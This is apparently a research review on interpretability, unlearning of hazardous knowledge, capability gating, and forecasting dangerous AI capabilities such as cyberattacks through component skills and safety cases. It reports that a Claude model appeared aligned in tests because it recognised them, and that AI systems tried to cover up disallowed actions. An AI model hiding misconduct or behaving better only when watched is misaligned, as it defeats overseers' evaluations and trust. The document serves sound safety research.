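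Cammarata's argument about neighbours is a partial answer to this. If researchers also understood the later neurons that take input from "pointed objects" and "socks", they would see what the combination leads to, and a neuron involved in a plan to take power would presumably look suspicious in itself. But this requires following the connections reliably, which the interference study found difficult in a network with a single layer. It also leaves out the unexplained neurons. In a model with a million neurons, 3 percent would be 30,000, and there is no reason to expect that dangerous behaviour wouldn't involve them.

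Cammarata's claim is also in some tension with VPD, though both come from Goodfire. The company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need several tools. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLP blocks as already fairly tractable and suggests parameter decomposition for attention and other methods for the residual stream. That division seems reasonable, since Cammarata's evidence concerns neurons and VPD's clearest advantage is in attention.

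### Whether to aim for a complete account

Some of the largest interpretability teams have meanwhile moved away from complete decomposition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal.

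Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8 percent. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about the change of strategy, uses the same case to show that a simple technique can do better than more complex ones.

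Another reason was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, relatives of the transcoder that re-express a network's activity as a small number of features. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and judged them by how accurately they reproduced the activity with few features, but later concluded that it had learned little from this. Tests on practical tasks were more informative and often disappointing. For instance, the researchers had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Braun and colleagues rely on a similar measure of accuracy in their main comparison between VPD and transcoders. Their emoticon edit is closer to the tests that Nanda and colleagues recommend, and fine-tuning still did better on it.

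Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus on decomposing models to understand them fully. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that recent models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need ways to monitor internal activity now. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what the model was representing during such incidents without waiting for a complete map of it.

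Doubts that a complete map is possible have also grown. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that teams mapping the features of the same model got different results, and that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay on Cammarata's claim, quotes a suggestion by Chris Olah of Anthropic that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

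Nanda and colleagues accept that more ambitious goals might succeed with time and investment, and they do not say that everyone should stop pursuing them. One critic, commenting on their post, objected that major discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can also reduce risk substantially. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if a method has to beat simpler techniques on a practical task, researchers will keep whatever wins, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

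Commercial interest also continues. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Anthropic's researchers could look for signs that Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests because a rate of zero had made them suspicious. They needed only one direction in the model's activity, and a list of every other part would have added little. Researchers have no such starting point for a harmful combination that nobody suspects, and this is the best reason to keep working on complete decomposition. But so far, the full decomposition by Braun and colleagues covers a model about 500 times smaller than Qwen3-32B, so developers who need to act soon will probably have to start with dangers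 they can already identify.

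## Removing one component to disable a combination

Researchers can test a map of how capabilities combine by removing one of the component skills it shows. If a composite capability needs that skill, removing the skill should disable the capability. The other component skills should still work separately, and so should abilities that never used the removed one.

Suppose a map of program repair shows that a model has to locate a fault before fixing it. Removing the part that locates faults should then stop the model from repairing programs, but it should still be able to write a short program from a description. If the model can still repair programs, the map is wrong or leaves out another way the model repairs them.

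A developer could also use removal to disable a dangerous ability, by taking out whichever of its components the model's harmless uses need least. Most attempts so far have used machine unlearning, which removes particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model while leaving the rest of its performance unchanged.

### Harmless parts of a harmful ability

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning is better suited to deleting identifiable records, such as a person's private details, than to controlling what a model can do. A single fact may be stored in a fairly small part of a network, but a capability draws on many pieces of knowledge, often from different subjects, and is spread more widely. When a dangerous capability arises from harmless pieces, there is no single harmful item to remove.

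A safety engineer and a saboteur both need to know how an industrial plant normally works and to reason about what would happen if a step went wrong. Removing that knowledge from a model would make it useless to the engineer, and removing the reasoning would damage nearly everything else the model does. Removal can also weaken a model's safeguards. A model that no longer understands a type of software vulnerability may fail to notice it in code it writes.

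The paper is an overview of open problems and does not measure how often dangerous abilities have this structure. Its argument also does not rule out a useful target, because a harmless component can have few uses. If a dangerous task needs five skills and one of them contributes little to anything else, removing that skill would stop the task with little effect on other abilities. A good map would help a developer find that skill, and Barez and colleagues recommend mapping how pieces of knowledge depend on one another before removing any of them.

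### Changing a fact and testing what depends on it

Editing a stored fact is a small version of the removal test in which the correct result is known. If the model uses the fact to answer a second question, changing the fact should change that answer too, but often it does not. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned a new prime minister's name. The model gives the new name when asked directly, but may fail to give the right party when asked which party the prime minister leads.

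They tested several editing methods on 3,000 sets of invented changes to facts, using questions that combine two to four facts. One older method, ROME, rewrites a fact in the MLP layer that seems to store it. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new fact 61.5 percent of the time but correctly answered only 12.5 percent of the questions that depended on it.

This is evidence against a simple map in which the network stores each fact once and reads it from the same place for every question. The experiments on linked facts suggest one reason. A network may look up a fact in its lower layers for a direct question but in its upper layers when the fact is the second step, so an edit in one place could miss the other. But models often fail to combine even unedited facts, and the comparison of editing methods does not show how well GPT-2 XL answered such questions before the edits. Some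 of the gap may come from this existing weakness.

The circuit-based method of Zhao and colleagues changes the parts that the model uses for the whole chain of facts:

1. It joins the original facts into one prompt, such as one asking for the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. A second prompt asks the same about Lionel Messi.
2. It compares the two prompts using EAP-IG, the search method from the work on circuits, and keeps the few thousand connections with the highest scores.
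3. It trains the model on the new fact, but allows changes only in the weight matrices that belong to those connections.

Each of those matrices W receives a correction made from two narrow matrices, B and A:

new W = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

The width r (32 here) limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its scale. In the basic version, the training text contains only the new fact, without any questions that depend on it.

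With this method, GPT-2 XL gave the new fact 73.9 percent of the time and answered 49.0 percent of the dependent questions. The best earlier method, which trains on extra questions that use the new fact, answered 40.5 percent of them. The advantage was smaller in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, where the two methods scored 59.3 and 56.3 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also varied which parts of GPT-2 Large the edit could change, using 1,000 of the cases:

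| Parts that could change | New fact alone | Dependent questions |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| The whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All MLP blocks | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| As many random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

The random connections are a weak control for composition, because with them the model mostly failed to learn the new fact. The middle two rows are more informative, because they differ by less than three points on the new fact but by 13 on the dependent questions. This suggests that attention also has to change for the model to use the fact elsewhere. The effect of circuit size also supports this. With only 100 to 300 connections, the model still recalled about 62 percent of the new facts, but its accuracy on questions joining four facts fell to about 25 percent.

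The method finds each circuit using the same chain of facts that the test asks about. To update or remove knowledge this way, a developer would therefore have to know the dependent questions in advance, and a fact about a prime minister could affect a very large number of them.

If circuits for different facts were similar, developers could reuse them. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large, measuring the overlap between all 19,900 pairs with the Jaccard index. The circuits overlapped substantially more than random sets of the same sizes. However, Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG's circuits overlap heavily even for unrelated tasks, so this result does not show that the shared parts specialise in joining facts.

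### Two attempts to remove hazardous knowledge

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, also used EAP-IG to decide which weights to change. Their targets came from WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The method ranks a model's MLP blocks by their influence on its answers to 50 of these questions and selects the top ten. It then trains those blocks to do worse on the hazardous material, without changing the weights that matter most for material the model should keep. It makes each change large enough to survive the weight rounding that companies often do before release.

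The table shows accuracy for the biology questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where guessing would give 25 percent. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Parts changed | WMDP questions to forget | WMDP questions to keep | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 76.3% | 60.3% |
| Chosen by EAP-IG | 43.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Random parts, same size | 50.0% | 47.1% | 47.0% |
| Lowest-ranked parts | 55.1% | 44.1% | 45.1% |

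The attribution helped, since changing the selected parts removed more of the target and did less damage than changing random ones, although the table covers only one random selection. The removal was much less precise within biology, where the model lost 33 points on the questions it was meant to forget and 24 on those it was meant to keep. In chemistry the losses were 20 and 14 points, and in cybersecurity 15 and 9. MMLU scores fell by three points or less in all three cases. The method therefore preserved general knowledge much better than knowledge close to the target, as one would expect if the model uses many of the same parts for both kinds of biology.

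Sadhu and colleagues also wanted to know whether the circuit had changed or whether a later part of the network was merely suppressing its output. They ran the attribution again after unlearning and calculated

divergence = sum of |score before − score after| ÷ sum of |score before|

A value near zero means the circuit still influences the answer as it did before. Sadhu and colleagues' method scored 1.14 on biology, compared with 0.74 for the random parts. But general damage can also produce a high score. Another unlearning method scored 1.43 and reduced MMLU accuracy to 29.5 percent. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also check how much changed outside the circuit.

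The researchers tested hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. They separately tested whether models could reproduce memorised text from the Harry Potter books, but neither kind of test requires a model to combine several skills in a longer task. They acknowledge that open-ended formats need further validation.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to protect the neighbouring knowledge directly. The study used pairs of requests on the same subject, one hazardous and one benign. The method records the model's internal activity on the benign requests, finds the main directions in that activity, V, and restricts every change to the directions at right angles to them:

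permitted change = ΔW × (I − VVᵀ)

ΔW is the change that training would otherwise make, and I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, and benign requests use only the first. If a hazardous request produces the activity (3, 1), the permitted change can respond to the 1 but not to the 3. The layer therefore processes whatever the two kinds of request have in common as it did before. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, the protected directions averaged only about 8 percent of the available dimensions, which left plenty of room for changes.

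Ronchetti then trained four small models to get worse at predicting hazardous text about cybersecurity, with these results before and after:

| Model | Complied with hazardous requests | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
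| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Qwen refused far more often but could still answer almost as many hazardous questions as before. SmolLM3 still hardly ever refused. Only Granite lost much of the targeted knowledge, and its MMLU score also fell by 20 points. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusal and does not erase the underlying facts.

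All four models still answered at least 99.8 percent of the matched benign requests. The study recorded whether a model complied but did not check whether its answers were right, so this result cannot show that the benign skills survived intact. Some of the hazardous requests may have needed several skills, but the study did not test whether the models could carry out those tasks either.

### Combining several restrictions

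Both unlearning studies produce one altered model for everyone. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, instead keep one set of weights and restrict it differently for each user, so that a vetted specialist could access knowledge that an anonymous user could not.

They first retrained two models with 1.7 billion weights so that each matrix in the MLP blocks became a product of two others, with its components in a fixed order. A gate on a matrix keeps the first r components and drops the rest. Qwen3-1.7B has 84 such matrices with ten settings each, which allows 10^84 configurations. The researchers searched for settings that lowered scores on one WMDP subject and did little other harm. A user under two restrictions gets the lower setting for every matrix:

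combined setting = min(setting under restriction 1, setting under restriction 2)

The paper's subtitle, *Security Composes, Utility Does Not*, refers to combining restrictions, and the paper does not study how skills combine. "Security composes" means that adding a second restriction should not undo the first. The claim does not cover several users who share their answers. The proof assumes that lowering a setting never raises accuracy, which was false in 383 of 2,016 measurements of single gates. But when the researchers tested combined restrictions on held-out questions, accuracy on a restricted subject never rose by more than 2.4 points, and no rise was statistically significant.

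Restrictions that are harmless separately can do serious damage together. Suppose the right answer to a question leads the next-best answer by 5 points, and each of two restrictions reduces that lead by 3. With either restriction alone, the right answer still leads by 2, but with both it trails by 1 and the model gets the question wrong. If every question were like this, neither restriction alone would reduce accuracy, but the two together would reduce it to zero. In SmolLM2-1.7B, no single restriction changed the score on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by about 17.

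The restrictions themselves were weak and not very specific. These are the percentage points that Qwen3-1.7B lost on the held-back questions:

| Restriction | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 |

Biology scores fell by about the same amount whichever subject the researchers had targeted. The chemistry restriction had looked much more selective on the questions they used to choose the settings, where it lowered chemistry scores by 16.0 points and biology scores by 5.2. A removal test can therefore make a map look more accurate than it is if the test reuses examples that helped to find the component.

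Vanagas and colleagues measured knowledge only with multiple-choice questions, so they did not test composite tasks either. Their result on utility still matters for maps of composition, because researchers cannot predict the effect of removing two parts from the effects of removing each one separately. They would have to remove parts in pairs to check how a map connects them.

### Interpreting a removal

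Researchers should first check whether the component has been removed. In Ronchetti's experiment with Qwen, it mostly remained. The fall in compliance therefore shows little about which knowledge the hazardous tasks need, because a model that refuses a task may still have every skill the task requires.

If removing a component also removes the composite capability, the result supports the map only if the damage is specific. The model should still have the other component skills, and removing random parts of the same size should harm the composite task less. Even then, the test confirms that one part is necessary but gives little evidence of how the parts fit together. Removing all knowledge of Texas might stop a model from naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, but that failure would be consistent with many different arrangements of the remaining steps.

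If a composite capability survives the removal of a component, the result is harder to interpret. As with any ablation, the task may never have needed that component, or another component may do the same job. Testing the skill on its own may also have missed a form of it that the model uses only in combinations, as happened with some of Qu's models.

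## Predicting dangerous tasks from measured component skills

Nobody can yet predict a network's capabilities from its internals, so forecasters mostly rely on behaviour. They test component skills and use the results to estimate how likely a model is to complete a larger task. The estimate can be wrong because the tests measure the skills badly, the forecaster missed some of the task's steps, or the forecaster combined the steps incorrectly.

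### Ability profiles

A model's average score on a benchmark is a poor guide to which questions it will get right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but that figure does not identify the problems it will probably solve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, therefore measure the questions as well as the models.

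Their test set, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), contains 16,108 questions from 63 kinds of task, each rated on 18 demands. Eleven of the demands are general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, five are branches of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or more. A language model rates the questions using written rubrics that define each level with examples.

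The scale for the amount of work separates long tasks from difficult ones. A model is much more likely to fail a test of ten simple additions, marked right only if all ten are right, than a test of one, but the longer test needs no more mathematical ability. A tester who ignored this would underestimate the model's arithmetic ability.

Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 language models. For each demand, they plotted a model's success rate against the demand level and used the curve to estimate the model's ability. The 18 estimates form its ability profile. Curves of this kind are common in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the standard formula:

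P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how steeply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. When a = 2, a model with an ability of 4 has an 88 percent chance of success at difficulty 3, 50 percent at difficulty 4 and 12 percent at difficulty 5.

The simplest prediction compares the model's ability profile with the question's demand profile. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only level 2. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues use an assessor, a separate statistical model trained on a language model's past results. Its inputs are a question's 18 ratings and a score for how hard the answer is to guess. The assessors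 predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the questions' text, and their advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks outside their training data.

These profiles describe which abilities a question needs, but not how those abilities have to work together. In the training experiments, some models had all the component skills but could not combine them without further training. Comparing abilities with demands would wrongly predict success for those models. An assessor might learn to predict such failures, but only if its training questions included similar combinations. ADeLe's questions also come from ordinary benchmarks, whereas repairing a program or attacking a network takes many actions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

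A model's behaviour also depends on its tendencies. More ability never hurts in the formula above, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500. The researchers therefore multiply two curves, one that rises and one that falls, so that success is likely only between a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

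P(success) = A × S(θ − l) × S(u − θ)

S is the S-shaped curve from the first formula, and A scales the peak to 1. The study pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and measured the resulting tendencies on one benchmark. These measurements predicted behaviour on other tasks, and using both abilities and tendencies gave better predictions than using either alone.

A forecast based only on skills therefore estimates what a model could do if it tried. This suits forecasting misuse when an attacker can override the model's reluctance, but not predicting what a model will do unprompted. The study's four tendencies were preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a tendency such as deceiving users.

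### Why a statistical factor need not be a mechanism

ADeLe starts with human ideas about ability. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, instead derived the skills from patterns in test scores. They collected the scores of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks and applied factor analysis, which approximates a large table of scores using a few hidden quantities called factors:

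scores = Θ × Λᵀ + remainder

Θ contains each model's level on each factor, and Λ contains each benchmark's loadings, which measure how strongly its scores depend on each factor. Eight factors captured most of the pattern. The researchers used language models to help name them, with labels such as "Long-document comprehension" and "Grad-level reasoning".

Some of the groupings did not match the usual categories. Two question-answering benchmarks, GPQA and TriviaQA, belonged mainly to different factors, while a mathematics benchmark and a summarisation benchmark shared one. The researchers suggest that the last two both reward exactness. A tester can also use the factors to estimate a new model's profile from a small selection of the benchmarks.

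The eight factors are not necessarily eight components inside the networks, because factor analysis uses only differences between models. If a mechanism worked equally well in all 60 models, it would produce no differences in their scores and could not show up as a factor, even if every benchmark depended on it. A single factor can also reflect several mechanisms. If the larger models had read more about both medicine and law, medical and legal scores would rise together and could form one factor, even if each network handled the two subjects in separate parts.

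The same scores also fit many different sets of factors. Suppose two benchmarks are uncorrelated. These two sets of loadings describe them equally well:

| | First solution: factors 1 and 2 | Second solution: factors 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.99 and 0 |
| Benchmark B | 0.7 and −0.7 | 0 and 0.99 |

In the first solution, both benchmarks depend on both factors, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a second solution in which each benchmark has its own factor. Researchers usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The pieces of a weight matrix are similarly ambiguous, but researchers can switch those pieces off and see what happens, which they cannot do with a table of scores.

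Maimon and colleagues describe their analogy with human test-takers as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)" and use "skill" only as a description. Zhou and colleagues add that the factors depend heavily on which models and benchmarks researchers include. To connect a factor to a mechanism, researchers would have to find a part of a network whose ablation lowers scores on that factor's benchmarks but leaves other scores mostly unchanged. Li and Subramani's difficulty in finding task-specific circuits suggests that this would be hard.

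### Breaking a harm into steps

To forecast a particular danger, risk modellers usually work backwards from the harm to the steps that lead to it, then estimate how an AI model would change each step. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is only an input to this calculation, because the harm also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how.

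Cyberattacks are a convenient case because security specialists already divide them into phases. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a standard list of seven phases, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. The researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack.

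For each kind, they looked for bottlenecks, the phases that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. AI helps attackers most if it makes a bottleneck easy. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, and one phase accounts for 60 of them. Automating that phase completely would reduce the total to 40 days, while automating a five-day phase would reduce it only to 95. Once AI has removed a bottleneck, another phase becomes the new one, so the analysis needs regular updates.

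Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 challenges that tested bottleneck skills. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40 percent on challenges about avoiding detection and about 6 percent on those about exploiting vulnerabilities. The model dates from late 2024, so the reasons it failed are more useful than its scores, which are no guide to current models. It often made small errors in commands, which did the most damage in long sequences, or kept trying variations of a generic strategy. Weaknesses like these can affect several phases at once, so it would be a mistake for forecasters to treat the phases as independent.

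Challenge scores still have to be converted into probabilities of real success. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to do this for one step of an attack on a large company. The scenario had six parts:

1. the number of criminal groups;
2. the number of attempts each group makes per year;
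3. the chance of getting in;
4. the chance of creating and installing working malware;
5. the chance of then achieving the group's aims; and
6. the damage from a successful attack.

The experts estimated only the fourth part. They started from a 25 percent chance of success without AI. They then considered five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the chance of success if that task were the hardest one the group's AI model could solve. Their estimates were 30 to 35 percent for the models of that time and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

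These modest increases could compound if the same model also helps with other steps, as it might. A rise from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent multiplies the chance of success by 1.2 to 1.4. If the third and fifth steps improved by the same factor, the whole attack would be 1.7 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed.

The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed. For the second-hardest task, three members of one group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 percent, while two members of the other gave 33 percent. The first group thought criminals with limited skills would gain a great deal from a model that could solve such hard technical problems. The second group argued that the puzzles are isolated, while real malware development involves many connected problems. Both groups had the same information about the component skills, so they disagreed largely about how those skills combine.

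The experts' estimates deserve little weight because only seven experts finished, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. The experts also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. More puzzles of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real steps, such as experiments that compare people working with and without a model.

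### Chained probabilities and shared causes

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended this approach to whole attacks. It covers nine scenarios, from simple phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each scenario is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which quantities affect others. The network combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack into an expected yearly loss.

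The chance of success comes from a chain of steps, all of which the researchers assume to be necessary:

P(attack) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that". Unlike the product rule for independent skills, this formula is always correct, because each term is conditional on the earlier successes. However, the terms are hard to estimate.

A shared cause can make the chance of success at a step, given success at every earlier step, very different from that step's average success rate. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all targets are badly defended. Each step works 90 percent of the time against a badly defended target and 30 percent of the time against a well-defended one, so its average success rate is 60 percent. An attacker who succeeds at the first step has probably found a badly defended target, so the second step is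 more likely to succeed. The chances of success at the five steps, given success at every earlier step, are 60, 75, 84, 88 and 89 percent.

| How the forecaster calculates | Chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the average success rates | 8% |
| Conditions each step on the previous one only | 19% |
| Conditions each step on all earlier ones | 30% |

The middle row matters because Murray and colleagues asked their experts to condition their estimate for each step only on the previous step. They argue that this is enough, since the attack fails if any step fails. This is correct if the experts assume that success at the previous step means all earlier steps succeeded too. An expert who considers the previous step alone will miss some of the dependence between steps, as in the table.

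The network includes one important shared cause, the AI model's score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. A higher score changes the estimates for many steps together. The scenarios also distinguish small companies from large ones, which captures some of the variation in defences. But the network omits other shared causes, such as a model's tendency to lose track of its aim during a long task. An attacker may also use the same method several times, and once it has worked, it is more likely to work again. The researchers simplify this by asking for one probability that covers every use of a method in an attack.

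Shared causes have the opposite effect when an attacker has alternatives. If either of two methods would be enough and they succeed independently, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Two methods that each work half the time give a 75 percent chance that at least one succeeds, if their failures are independent. If both fail against the same targets, the chance stays at 50 percent. A forecast that ignores shared causes can therefore be too low for a chain of necessary steps and too high for a set of alternatives.

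In seven of the nine scenarios, the network estimated that the best AI models of the time increased the risk. However, human experts provided estimates for only one scenario. For the rest, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five experts. In the scenario with both kinds of estimates, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans but lower numbers for quantities such as damage. The increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and present them as a way to find where experts disagree. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events, so a network with explicit assumptions about them is an improvement.

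### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs a test in which a model has to carry out a simulated attack on a network in 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. If all the steps are equally hard and independent, the success rate at each one is the 32nd root of the overall rate:

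0.3^(1/32) = 96.3%

0.6^(1/32) = 98.4%

On this reading, a small gain at each step doubled the success rate for the whole attack, which would be a good example of multiplicative emergence. But many other combinations of skills would also produce 3 successes in 10:

| Assumption about the steps | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 32 equal steps, one try at each | 96.3% per step |
| 32 equal steps, up to three independent tries at each | 67% per try |
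| 28 certain steps and four equally hard ones | 74% at each hard step |
| 31 certain steps and one hard one | 30% at the hard step |

Retries help a lot because an agent can often see that a command has failed and try something else. With retries, a model that fails a third of its tries at every step would do as well overall as one that almost never fails but cannot retry. The later version would then need to succeed on 75 percent of its tries. Retries could help less than this if the model keeps repeating the same mistake.

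Whether the steps are equally hard affects what the result predicts for other attacks. If they are, an attack with 64 such steps would succeed 9 percent of the time. If one hard step caused all the failures and the additional steps were easy, the rate would stay at 30 percent. A single hard step would also give a developer an obvious place to add a defence.

The per-step figure also depends on how the designers divided the attack into steps. If they had used 64 smaller steps, the same 3 successes would imply a success rate of 98.1 percent per step. A model might also reach the end by a route that avoids some of the listed steps.

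The number of attempts is small as well. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent, and with 6 in 10 it is about 26 to 88 percent. Two models with the same true rate of 45 percent would differ by at least three successes in 10 attempts each about a quarter of the time, so these results alone are weak evidence that the later version is better.

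Records of where the failed attempts ended would help more than the totals. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, with no retries, failures would occur along the whole chain, and a failed attempt would complete about 12 steps on average. If most failures came at the same few steps, those steps would be the bottlenecks. To detect shared causes, testers could check whether attempts that struggled early were more likely to struggle later.

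The result is much stronger evidence about what the model can do. Three successes show that it can complete this simulated attack, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one.

### Arguments that a model cannot cause a harm

Developers also use component skills to argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. One of the simplest kinds is an inability argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe its standard structure, and Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, apply it to cyberattacks. It has four main stages:

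1. Experts list the ways in which someone could use the model to cause the harm.
2. For each way, they choose a proxy task, a safe test that the model should be able to pass if it can help cause the harm in that way.
3. Testers try hard to get the model to pass, for instance by training it on worked examples, and it still fails.
4. The developer concludes that the model cannot cause the harm.

The reasoning is

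harm requires route 1, or route 2, …, or route n

each route requires its proxy task

the model fails every proxy task

therefore the model cannot cause the harm

Showing that a model cannot complete a dangerous task can take much less work than forecasting its chance of success. A forecaster has to estimate every step, whereas a developer only has to find, in each route, one necessary step that the model cannot perform. But the developer has to list every route. Suppose a listed route has a 1 percent chance of success and an unlisted one has a 20 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 21 percent, and more precise tests of the listed route would not reveal the error.

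Networks use methods that people would not think to list. For example, Llama 3 3B seemed to get from a film to its director's year of birth without an intermediate step for the director. If such a model failed to name the director, that would not prove it couldn't give the year. The second line can also fail, because some of Qu's models almost always failed a separate test of a skill but used it successfully inside combinations.

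Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams, the people who look for ways a model could cause harm, will miss some, so they ask only that a red team be about as good at finding them as the model and the people who might misuse it. This is hard to prove, particularly because people keep inventing better software for turning language models into agents. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases". They also point out that skills can interact, so scores on separate tests may not reflect what a model can do when it combines those skills.

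One reply is to concentrate on the easiest routes. Goemans and colleagues suggest that if a model cannot help with the simplest harmful attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works if tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for models as for people. But Zhou and colleagues note that language models may solve very hard university-level mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic. So a route that experts leave out because it seems too difficult might be easier for a model than one they consider simple.

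Another reply is to require a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing component tasks and easier versions of the harmful task, to show that the model is far from success. This seems the best answer to the problem of unlisted routes. If a model fails at nearly all the relevant component skills, an unlisted route would probably also require a skill it lacks. A model that fails at only one could still succeed by a route that avoids that skill. Removing knowledge to create the inability carries the same risk, since it may leave another route intact.

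A model could also devise a strategy itself. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well it can plan, because a poor planner is unlikely to find a strategy that the red team missed. A model's poor planning offers little protection when a skilled person does the planning and uses the model only for separate steps.

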